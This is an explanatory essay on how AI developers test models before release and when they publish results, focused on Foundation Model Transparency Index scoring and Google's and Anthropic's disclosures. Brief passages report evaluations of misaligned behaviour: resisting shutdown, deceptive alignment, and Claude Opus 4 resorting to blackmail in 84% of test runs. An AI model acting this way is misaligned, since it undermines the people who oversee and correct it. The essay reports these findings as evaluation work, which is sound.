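# Evaluating AI models before release and publishing the results by launch

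## What developers are asked to test and publish

Pre-release evaluation is the testing an AI developer does on a new model before the public can use it. Some tests measure how well the model writes software or solves biology problems. Others check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually publish at least part of the results, in a document that may range from two to three hundred pages.

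When a new model is released, outsiders have few ways to learn what it can do other than the developer's published test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large international group of researchers, that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, evaluate and deploy most of the advanced models. People who assess how open these companies are therefore ask whether the developer measured each model's abilities before release and whether the results were public by then.

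### From a test question to a published number

A capability evaluation is a structured test that measures "what AI systems can and cannot do" (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models to compare their scores.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 leading models on 544 questions, nearly all of them easy for people. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Each model answered every question six times, without a search engine or other tools. A second AI model then compared each answer with the correct one and marked it right or wrong.

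If a model answers the mugs question correctly in five of six tries, its score on that question is 5/6, or 83%. The average of these scores over all 544 questions is called pass@1, the chance that a single try succeeds. This is the figure developers most often advertise. The five best models in the study reached 96% to 98%.

The same six answers can produce quite different scores, though. Testers may instead measure the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4). Only one of the six answers is wrong, so any four must include a right one, and the score is 100%. Testers may also measure the chance that all four succeed (pass^4). There are 15 ways to pick four answers out of six, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong one, so the score falls to 33%. Kelly and colleagues require a model to be right on all sixteen tries across four closely related questions, and the same five models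 averaged 85.8% on that measure.

So a published percentage means little to a reader who doesn't know the scoring rule. Carro and colleagues list other choices that affect the score, including the exact version of the model, the wording of the prompts, the tools available and the computing budget for each answer. Adjusting these to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Many tasks, such as writing a long piece of software, also have no single right answer, so a person or another model has to grade the result against written criteria.

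### Capability and risk

A risk evaluation tests whether a model could cause or enable harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model is able to do serious damage, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. Alignment evaluations test whether it would do such damage, for example by checking whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it.

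Counting mugs is only a capability evaluation, and testing whether a model resists shutdown is only a risk evaluation. Hacking tests are both, because a model that can find a flaw for the software's owner can also find one for an attacker.

The layout of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, shows the overlap. A long chapter headed "Capabilities" reports results for coding, mathematics, vision, law and finance. Hacking has its own chapter, which covers both the model's skill and attempts to break the safeguards around it. One biology test, on the protein shells of viruses, is among the risk evaluations, while others, on protein data and on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, are listed under capabilities. The placement of a biology test evidently depends on what the developer fears from the skill, and another company could sort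 the same tests differently.

Ordinary benchmarks can also give early warning of high-risk capabilities. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats general reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering as precursors of such capabilities. Microsoft tests its most advanced models on benchmarks for these skills. It uses a deeper assessment to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability and to rate its risk from low to critical.

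Although the two kinds of result overlap, they differ in commercial value. A high coding score helps sell a model, but a finding that it gives real help to weapon-makers does not. In spring 2025, for example, Google was advertising its new Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on common benchmarks while the model's safety report was still missing, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

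An evaluation report is any document in which a developer publishes test results for a model. Companies mostly call these reports model cards, system cards or technical reports, but the names don't reliably indicate what the reports contain. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the page that collects the company's own, describes them as "simple, structured overviews", while Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long.

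### The path from training to general availability

Testing starts well before the model is finished. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months, and then refine it in a second phase that Bengio and colleagues describe as alternating between further training and testing. Developers save versions of the model, called snapshots, along the way. A result from an early snapshot may not hold for the version customers get, so Anthropic specifies that its figures come from the final snapshots unless marked otherwise. Shevlane and colleagues also want risk evaluations at regular intervals during training, because a bad enough result could be a reason to pause.

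The next stage is often internal use, in which the developer's own staff use the model inside the company, before any launch or without one. This use can be substantial. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of its development. They also note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, so developers can publish results before launch as well as on the day or afterward. A promise to test a model "before deployment" is ambiguous at this stage. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, "deploy" can in most cases cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly include use inside the company.

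The developer may then give selected testers access to the model. Some are third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test the model or review the developer's tests. For Mythos 5, these included METR, a research nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Other testers are business partners who try the model on real work.

Launch is the first day that people outside the company and its chosen testers can use the model, even if the developer doesn't yet call it finished. Many models first appear as a public preview and reach general availability later, when the developer declares them a finished product for all customers. A company that ties its report to general availability can therefore have a model in public use for some time without one. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote explaining that Google released it "as an experimental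 model only". Google seems to think that experimental releases don't need a card, though it doesn't state this in the footnote.

A developer can also release the same model to different people in different forms. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with added safeguards that pass hacking requests to an older and weaker model. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Anthropic ran some tests on one version and some on the other, and labels which version it used. Without those labels, a reader could easily mistake a Mythos 5 score for a score of the public version, or see a Fable 5 score and miss an ability that the safeguards hide.

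Shevlane and colleagues argue that testing should continue after launch, because users discover behaviour that nobody foresaw and developers keep updating the model. Developers also revise their reports after launch. Anthropic dated its system card June 9, 2026, the day of the launch, and had issued two rounds of corrections by June 25. One correction changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed chapter, and another fixed the account of how Anthropic had graded one of its benchmarks. Such revisions are healthy, but they make it harder to tell whether a report was published by launch. Google's list, for instance, gives the date of the latest update for nearly every card, and that date alone doesn't show when the card first appeared.

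### How publication became expected

The idea of a standard report is older than today's chatbots. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) were thinking of systems such as face recognition and filters for abusive comments when they wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition products made far more errors on some groups of people than on others, but only after the products were in use. The paper proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model, giving its intended uses, the data and measures used to test it, and the results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type.

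*Model Cards for Model Reporting (2019)* recommends that released models "be accompanied by documentation detailing their performance characteristics". It sets no date, but "accompanied" suggests that the card should arrive with the model, and the paper's complaint about errors found too late makes little sense otherwise. The proposal was not binding, and people who adopted the format did not always fill it in. *MetaGAI (2026)*, a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of cards, in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

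Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that on July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, but may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

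The clause covers only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a developer slightly behind the leaders had no obligations under it. It also sets no date for publication. The document's introduction comes closer, describing a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them and including publication of the test results in that duty. A reader could fairly conclude that the results should be published before release, but only by inference from the introduction. As PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, the commitments also left open who would hold the companies to account.

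Outsiders soon began scoring developers on transparency. A notable example is the index that Stanford HAI presented in October 2023 in *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The next promises came at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, where sixteen organisations, including Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati ones, agreed to a text that AGORA reproduces in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page for the commitments (2024). The signatories promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable and unsuitable uses. They also promise to be open with the public about how they assess and manage risk, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

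The Seoul text sets deadlines for assessing risks and for publishing a safety framework, but not for publishing the results of testing a particular model. Signatories must assess risks "before deploying that model or system". They had to publish the framework, a general plan for handling severe risks, by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The promises of 2023 and 2024 leave developers considerable freedom over when to publish. A developer that delays its tests until after launch has broken the Seoul commitment, but one that tests before launch and publishes two months later may well have kept it, at least to the letter. It is hard to say how long a delay amounts to not publishing at all. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since added binding duties.

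### Two questions and three views

Much of the dispute is over what counts as rigorous and what counts as on time. Rigour depends on the quality of the measurement and on whether the report gives enough detail for someone else to check it. Timeliness depends on which event the deadline is counted from, and on whether a late report is still mostly as useful as a prompt one. The two requirements conflict because careful testing takes weeks, and a developer under pressure to launch can meet a strict deadline by testing less.

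One view is that developers should publish by launch, so that people can read the results before relying on the model. Another is that the report could come later, or on a regular schedule that doesn't depend on launches. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for models in internal use, with benchmark scores due at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

Proponents of the third view focus on who does the testing, and want outsiders to examine the model before launch. Shevlane and colleagues raise the possibility of a compulsory minimum period for this testing. At present, outside testers often get much less than they need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little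 time.

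## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores evaluations and their timing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how transparent they are about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check each company's disclosures against 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and award one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, a company earns the point for indicator 44 if it tested the model's capabilities before release and published the results at release, and the point for indicator 48 if it did the same for risks.

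Those two points are a small part of the total. The other 98 cover topics such as training data, energy use, terms of service and whistleblower protections, so a company's overall score is a poor guide to how it handles evaluations. In 2025 Writer, which sells its models to businesses, scored 72 and OpenAI scored 35, but OpenAI earned both evaluation points while Writer earned only the one for capabilities.

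### How the wording changed

Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked whether the developer had rigorously evaluated the model's capabilities and reported the results before or at the model's initial release. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same question. The note for scorers defined a rigorous evaluation narrowly, as one that precisely quantified the model's behaviour in relation to its capabilities, and a clear evaluation of several capabilities was enough for the point. By that definition, almost any table of benchmark scores is rigorous, regardless of how good the benchmarks are or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance.

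*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the question and dropped the word "rigorously". The developer must now evaluate "the model's capabilities prior to its release" and "disclose them concurrent with release". Scorers still look for "precise quantifications" and still accept an incomplete evaluation if it covers several capabilities.

The explicit requirement that testing come before release changes little, since a developer that reports results at release has already run the tests. Removing the word "initial" could matter more. Suppose a company opens a preview in March, publishes its results in April and declares general availability in June. The results look late under the old wording, but the new wording lets the company argue that it published them two months before release.

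The Foundation Model Transparency Index says that release "falls along a spectrum" in its note on a different indicator, which covers the stages of release. The note mentions general availability, the publication of a model's weights, and A/B testing, in which a company tries out a model on some of its users. But the notes on evaluation don't specify which of these stages sets the deadline.

### The companion indicators

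A developer earns the point for indicator 43 by listing the capabilities it specifically trained for during post-training, the refinement phase. Earlier editions gave a point for almost any description of what the model could do, and Wan and colleagues saw no use in descriptions as broad as "text generation". The sample answer in the new notes lists coding, factual retrieval, languages other than English and tool use. With such a list, readers could check whether the developer had tested the skills it was trying to build, not just those on which the model happened to do well. Indicator 44 therefore requires the developer to publish figures for the listed capabilities.

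Indicator 45 covers external reproducibility, or whether outsiders can rerun the tests. Wan and colleagues thought the earlier editions had no clear standard for this, so they now require open-source code and prompts. The code may differ from what the developer ran internally, but it must reproduce the results of every capability evaluation.

Indicator 46 covers train-test overlap, the share of a test's content that also appeared in the model's training data. Overlap can inflate a score because the model may have memorized the answers. The developer must publish a figure for every capability test whose results it reports and explain how it calculated the overlap. One common method is to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. The index's sample answer gives illustrative overlaps of 1.6% for a coding benchmark and 9% for a test of tool use.

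For risks, the developer must list every risk it considered (indicator 47) and report precise results for the majority of them (indicator 48). The bar is lower for capabilities, where scorers accept "any clear, but potentially incomplete, evaluation of multiple capabilities".

The two example answers also differ. The risks example gives the rate at which harmful requests got past the model's defences, from 1% for harassment to 12% for bioweapon design. The capabilities example names four benchmarks but gives no scores, although the note beside it requires precise figures. Neither example includes a date, so if a company followed the format, scorers would have to find out separately whether it had published its results on time.

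### From disclosures to scores

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The team used public documents to compile reports on six other companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, because it considered them too significant to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, so they have no scores. Each report covers the company's flagship model as of May 2025.

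Even specialists can easily miss public information. For the six companies that hadn't written reports, the team also ran an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed, and on an average of eight it missed information they had found. People still had to check its findings, because it often returned material that only looked relevant.

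Two members of the team then scored every company on every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement this high suggests that the notes are clear enough for two people to apply consistently, but it isn't evidence that the notes cover the right things, since two scorers can also agree when they apply a weak criterion.

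Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to reply, whether or not it had submitted a report. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their total scores rose by 9.7 points. The average final score was about 41, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage.

For most indicators this back-and-forth is harmless or even useful, because a company can become more transparent by disclosing something new. But indicators 44 and 48 concern timing. A company that writes to the scorers in August can point them to a document they overlooked, but it can't change when a document came out, so only documents that already existed at release should count for these two indicators.

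It isn't clear that scorers always held to this. In its report for the Index, IBM gave its risk results directly instead of pointing to a document such as the model's technical report. Wan and colleagues cite this as an example of companies' answers becoming fuller. The passage they quote gives seven scores for Granite 3.0, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. However, the team scored IBM on its flagship model, Granite 3.3. IBM may well have published results for the newer model on time, but the quoted figures don't show that.

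### The results for 2025

Twelve of the 13 companies earned the point for capability evaluations. The exception was Midjourney, whose model generates images. Seven companies listed the capabilities they had trained for, two (AI21 Labs and IBM) published code and prompts, and none disclosed train-test overlap.

The average across these four indicators was 40%, one of the better results in the Index for questions about the model itself. Most of that comes from the point for publishing results, and the other three indicators averaged 23%. Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned only that point of the four, so they published results without the information outsiders would need to check them.

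Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the corresponding point for risks. Nine companies listed the risks they considered, but five of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Writer) didn't publish results that satisfied the scorers. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned nothing on any of the five risk indicators. IBM was the only company to publish what outsiders would need to rerun its risk tests.

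Wan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the marketing value of capability results and partly to liability, because publishing risk results could make consumers and businesses harmed by the model more likely to sue.

The marketing half of this explanation fits the evidence well. The material the scorers had when assessing Anthropic's capability evaluations included its launch announcement, which called Claude Opus 4 "the best coding model in the world" and gave its benchmark scores. A company that writes an ordinary product announcement has done most of what indicator 44 requires.

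The liability half is harder to judge, because Wan and colleagues don't test it, and companies with similar exposure behave differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to both consumers and businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic published risk results and Google didn't earn the point. Risk information also doesn't always hurt sales. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses may want detailed risk evaluations when choosing a model, since they take on some of its risks when they build on it. That could explain why IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, are among the four. But Amazon and Writer also sell mainly to businesses and didn't earn the point. Fear of lawsuits probably matters, but the company's own choice seems to matter at least as much.

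Part of the gap also comes from the scoring notes, which set different standards. Twelve companies met a standard that allows partial results, and four met one that requires results for most of the listed risks. Equal standards would narrow the gap but probably not eliminate it, because four companies earned no risk points.

Comparisons between years need similar care because, for 2025, the team replaced or altered all but nine of the indicators, often to make them stricter, and changed the set of companies. The average total was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest result on December 9. Some of the decline is real, since OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. But the averages can't show whether companies got better or worse at publishing evaluations on time.

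No 2026 edition appears to have been published. The project page at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 edition as current in July 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 paper, not a new edition. The scores are based on models, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, that have long had successors.

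### Google and Anthropic on six indicators

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* and its counterpart for Anthropic show each company's answers next to the scorers' reasons. The two companies' scores on the six indicators are nearly identical.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Anthropic (Claude 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A list of the capabilities trained for in post-training | 0 | 0 |
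| 44 | Capability results, published at release | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | Code and prompts to rerun the capability tests | 0 | 0 |
| 46 | Train-test overlap for every capability test | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | A complete list of the risks considered | 1 | 1 |
| 48 | Results for most of those risks, published at release | 0 | 1 |

Both companies failed indicator 43 because they described what their models were good at rather than what they had deliberately trained them to do. Under a strict reading, they couldn't have earned indicator 44 either, since its results are supposed to match the list from indicator 43, but the scorers accepted results for capabilities that each company had mentioned elsewhere. Anthropic had complained that it couldn't tell how to separate the capabilities it had optimised for from the rest, which is a fair objection to a rule about general-purpose models.

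Google's answer on capabilities gave scores on more than ten benchmarks, including 63.2% on a test of software engineering and 17.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult exam. Google described these as "an example of results at a specific moment in time", because it keeps updating its evaluations, but didn't say which moment. The scorers awarded the point for the large number of evaluations and didn't mention timing in their explanation. Google was advertising benchmark results while its safety report was still missing, so it may have met the deadline for capabilities anyway.

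On reproducibility, Anthropic replied that it used standard benchmarks that anyone can find online. Stanford CRFM rejected this because the questions alone aren't enough to reproduce a score. For a benchmark in which the model acts as an airline or retail agent, Anthropic had added instructions encouraging Claude to make better use of its reasoning. Anthropic also hadn't published how it turned problems from a mathematics competition into a test for a model. Without those details, an outsider who got a different score couldn't tell why.

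Google and Anthropic both scored zero for train-test overlap, as the rule requires, but Google disclosed considerably more. It described several methods for removing test questions from its training data, and said that it also used private benchmarks, which are less likely to leak. It gave no figure for the overlap that remained. Anthropic gave no information.

Google then failed on risks because it didn't report enough specific numbers. Four of the ten risks it listed came from its framework for severe dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, the acceleration of AI research, and deceptive alignment, in which a model might work against human control. The other six were kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment. The scorers found results for the four severe risks, but for the content categories they found only broad safety tests that didn't separate the categories.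 Google also reported that human reviewers had found most apparent violations to be false alarms or minor, but the scorers didn't count this because it wasn't a precise figure.

Google got no point because its results covered only four of the ten risks it listed, which is not a majority. If it had listed only those four severe risks, the same results would have covered the whole list and might well have earned the point. The rule can therefore penalise a developer for listing risks thoroughly. It also gives harassment the same weight as help with biological weapons, although most people would worry much more about a missing result for biological weapons.

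Fortune reported that Google published its model card when people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company was calling a preview, but the scorers' reasons don't mention the delay. Wan and colleagues' headline result is that only four of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported them at release. In Google's case, at least, the zero reflects incomplete figures rather than late publication.

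Anthropic earned the risk point with a long series of results from its system card, some of them unflattering. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. It also solved 22 of 39 hacking challenges. The scorers justified the point by repeating the indicator's wording, so they asserted that the results were on time without giving a date.

### How much a point is worth

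A developer fails Indicator 44 if it releases a model with no capability results. This rule is simple enough to apply easily to companies as different as IBM and Alibaba. But nearly every company now earns the point, including IBM, which had the highest total in the history of the Index, and xAI, which tied for the lowest in 2025.

A yes-or-no point also doesn't reflect how well a developer measured. Two companies could each publish a score of 60% on the same coding benchmark on launch day, even if one tested the final version of its model with suitable tools and repeated each task many times, while the other ran each task once on an early snapshot with a poor prompt. If they do the same for a few other skills, both earn the point. Careless capability testing mostly hurts the company that does it, because it tends to make the product look worse, but careless risk testing makes the model look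 safer. A developer could therefore satisfy indicator 48 with precise numbers that badly understate the danger.

The companion indicators reduce this problem, since published prompts and overlap figures would help outsiders spot a bad measurement. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that without such information it is unclear how far to trust the results. But each companion indicator is a separate point, so a company that fails all of them can still earn the point for publishing. The companion indicators also reward disclosure more than quality. A company that reported an overlap of 40% on every benchmark would meet the requirement, although its scores would be nearly worthless as a measure of skill. For tests of chemical and biological dangers, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed reporting standard called STREAM.

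Some of the companion indicators may also be harder to satisfy than they look. Anthropic told the scorers that it keeps certain risk tests private because they contain dangerous information and because it wants to keep them out of training data. The second reason applies to capability tests too. Publishing all of a test's prompts makes it reproducible, but future models may train on them, which would increase the overlap that indicator 46 is meant to expose. Wan and colleagues don't require developers to publish everything they use internally, but they do require enough to reproduce every result, which makes it hard to keep a test private.

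Indicators 44 and 48 also each combine several conditions in one point. The developer must have tested the model before release, published the results at release, and given precise figures for enough capabilities or risks. When a developer scores zero, only the written reasons show which condition it failed. The Index makes those reasons public, which is a strength, but a chart of company scores leaves them out. To measure timing properly, scorers would need to record when the developer finished testing, published the results and first gave the public access to the model. The entries for Google and Anthropic on indicators 44 and 48 contain none of these dates.

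## The case for publishing results by launch day

The team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index wants results to be public by launch. Its founding paper, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, calls transparency "a vital precondition for public accountability". California's legislators wrote a similar deadline into SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the bill required large developers to publish their reports at or before deployment or face fines. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that most of these companies already published such documents, "albeit inconsistently", so the bill largely made an existing practice mandatory.

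There are five separate reasons to publish results by launch day, some much stronger than others. Supporters of the deadline tend to give only one or two.

### Decisions in the first days

Many people decide whether to use a new model soon after it comes out, and a later report can't inform that decision. Wan and colleagues note that investors, journalists and the public rely on published results to judge which models are most useful. A business that wants a model for customer service has to pick one, write software around it and train its staff. If it learns three weeks later that the model often leaks personal information, it must redo the work or accept the leaks.

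Developers also encourage customers to decide quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026, and sold it at half price until November 30, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026). A report published 22 days after release would have come out on December 2, after the discount ended. Such a delay is realistic, because *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google took about three weeks to publish that model's card.

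This reason is weaker for capability results, which customers can often get elsewhere. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published its own scores for Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, the day Google announced the model. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) covers coding, visual reasoning, speed and cost, among other things. Those scores don't show whether Neon would help someone build a weapon, and an outside firm would probably struggle to find that out in a day.

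However, the customer is often not the person at risk. A company choosing a customer-service model has good reason to care whether the model leaks personal data, but little commercial reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen. For the most severe risks, the public and the government need the report more than customers do.

### A 22-day delay at the pace of 2026

A delay in publishing results matters more the faster a developer releases models. Constantin lists four Gemini 4 models released in seven weeks: Argon on September 30, Carbon on November 10, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18. The average gap between releases was about 16 days.

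Suppose a developer releases models at exactly that average pace and publishes every report 22 days late. It launches model A on day 0 and model B on day 16. The report on A comes out on day 22, when B has already been out for six days. The report on B comes out on day 38, more than five days after the launch of model C. Throughout the first seven weeks, there is no published report on the newest model.

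With a gap of 16.3 days between launches, publishing each report seven days after launch leaves the newest model without a report 43% of the time (7 divided by 16.3). If the delay is as long as the gap or longer, the newest model never has a report.

The average is a little misleading because launches aren't evenly spaced. Google's gaps were 41, 2 and 6 days. With a 22-day delay, Argon would have gone without a report for 22 of its 41 days as the newest model, and Carbon and Hydrogen for all of theirs. In total, Google's newest model would have lacked a report for 30 of the 49 days, or 61%. Google's smaller Flash models came out more slowly. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) implies an average gap of about 35 days.

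| Release pattern | Published at launch | 7 days late | 22 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even gaps of 16.3 days (the Gemini 4 average) | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| Gaps of 41, 2 and 6 days (the actual Gemini 4 launches) | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Even gaps of 35.3 days (the Flash average) | 0% | 20% | 62% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came out three weeks after the previous Flash update, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). A report published 22 days after the earlier model's release would therefore have come out after its successor.

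The delays in the table are hypothetical. Google DeepMind lists an October 13 update to Argon's card, so the card existed within 13 days of launch and may have existed at launch.

The table also overstates the loss, because people keep using a model after a newer one appears. Carbon was still on sale when Neon came out, so a late report would still have helped Carbon's users. Argon had been out for 49 days when Neon replaced it in the Gemini app, and a 22-day delay is 45% of that time. At this pace, a report that is three weeks late probably misses about half of a model's most prominent period, which is a serious loss but less than the table's 100%.

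### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can respond to a bad test result by adding safeguards, limiting access or withdrawing the model. It loses most of those options when it publishes the weights, because other people can download the files, run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. If testers report a danger three weeks after release, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

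Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index had published the weights of their flagship models. Three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) didn't earn the point for risk results, even though mistakes are hardest to correct once a model's weights are public. Stanford HAI counts those three among the most influential developers of open models, and warns that publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about risk assessment.

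A launch-day deadline is poorly suited to this problem, though, because if a developer posts the weights and the report together, outsiders learn of a danger only when it is too late to prevent it. The deadline does help indirectly. The developer has to finish its tests before uploading the weights, so its own staff have a chance to stop the release. Companies that host open models can also read the report before offering the model to customers. But for outsiders to object in time, the report would have to come out days or weeks before the weights. Anyone who takes irreversible releases seriously should probably want an earlier deadline.

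### Whether the testing came first

A developer that publishes results at launch must already have run the tests, and outsiders have few other ways to check that the testing came first. If the report comes three weeks later, the developer may have tested before launch and been slow to write up the results, or it may have tested after launch. The report could look the same either way.

On April 2, 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, the company still had not published a model card, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), so the public had only the company's statement that it had tested the model.

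The card that eventually appeared was six pages long and didn't show whether Google had finished its safety testing before releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations on X for the late, thin card. Google might not have finished testing before release, and perhaps still hadn't, or it might have finished but now withheld results until a model was open to all its users. In the first case Google released a model without knowing how dangerous it was, and in the second it knew and didn't tell anyone.

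Governments have the same problem. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that many governments will want to be confident that a developer has tested a model properly before they allow it to be deployed.

Still, a report published by launch shows only that the developer had results by then, not that anyone considered them when deciding to launch. Executives might have set the launch date a month in advance and received the results the night before. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardized reporting, asks for a timeline from running the tests to publishing the results, including who received them at each stage. An accurate timeline would show whether the people who approved the launch had seen the results first.

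### Choosing what to report

A delay also lets the developer see how the public reacts before it decides what to publish. Imagine a developer that ran ten risk tests on a model and got bad results on two, one for harassment and one for hacking. If it reports at launch, it has to choose what to include without knowing what users will discover. After a three-week delay, it knows that users are complaining about harassment and that nobody has noticed the hacking problem. It can then publish the harassment result along with a fix, leave out the hacking result, and look candid.

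This is an example of what scientists call the file drawer problem, in which disappointing studies tend to go unpublished. *Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to explain how they deal with it. A launch-day deadline solves only part of the problem. It stops the developer from tailoring the report to the public reaction, but the developer could still drop both bad results before launch. It is hard to say how often developers would do this. Outsiders rarely know every test a developer ran, so they would have trouble noticing an omission.

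A developer could also get the same protection more easily. *Evaluation Cards* mentions cryptographic commitments as a safeguard for material that evaluators can't make public, and a developer could use one for the report itself. It would finish the report before launch, compute a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and post only the hash on launch day. When the report came out weeks later, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the file hadn't changed. This would show that the developer wrote the report by launch, without knowing the public's reaction. A supporter of launch-day publication who cares mainly about keeping developers honest could therefore accept a later report, but one who cares about informing customers couldn't, because some customers would have to choose a model before the report came out.

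### Pressure on a product in wide use

Critics have the most influence before people come to depend on a model. If a report reveals a serious flaw on launch day, the developer can restrict the model without upsetting many customers. After a few months, businesses have built products on it and would object to losing it. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* similarly argues that governments need to hear of accidents early enough to step in before the accidents escalate.

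Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI reached 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, faster than any earlier technology. That figure is for AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how soon the pressure on a single model fades.

There is some evidence against the idea. Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app after seven weeks, so a developer can evidently change the model inside a popular product when it wants to. Pressure over Gemini 2.5 Pro also continued after launch, when British lawmakers scrutinized the delay in publishing its documents, as Stanford HAI notes. But those lawmakers were concerned with missing documents, and getting a company to publish a document is probably much easier than getting it to withdraw a model that people rely on. Of the five reasons, this one has the least evidence.

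### What the case assumes

The case for a launch-day deadline depends partly on someone reading the report soon after launch. Few customers are likely to read hundreds of pages, but they may not need to if journalists and specialists do, as Bankston did with Google's card. If nobody reads the report in the first weeks, it can't guide customers or create pressure for changes. It also can't warn anyone about an irreversible release, although the deadline may still have made the developer test first. The two reasons that concern honesty still hold, because a report published on launch day records what the developer had tested and was willing to admit, and an investigator can use that record a year later.

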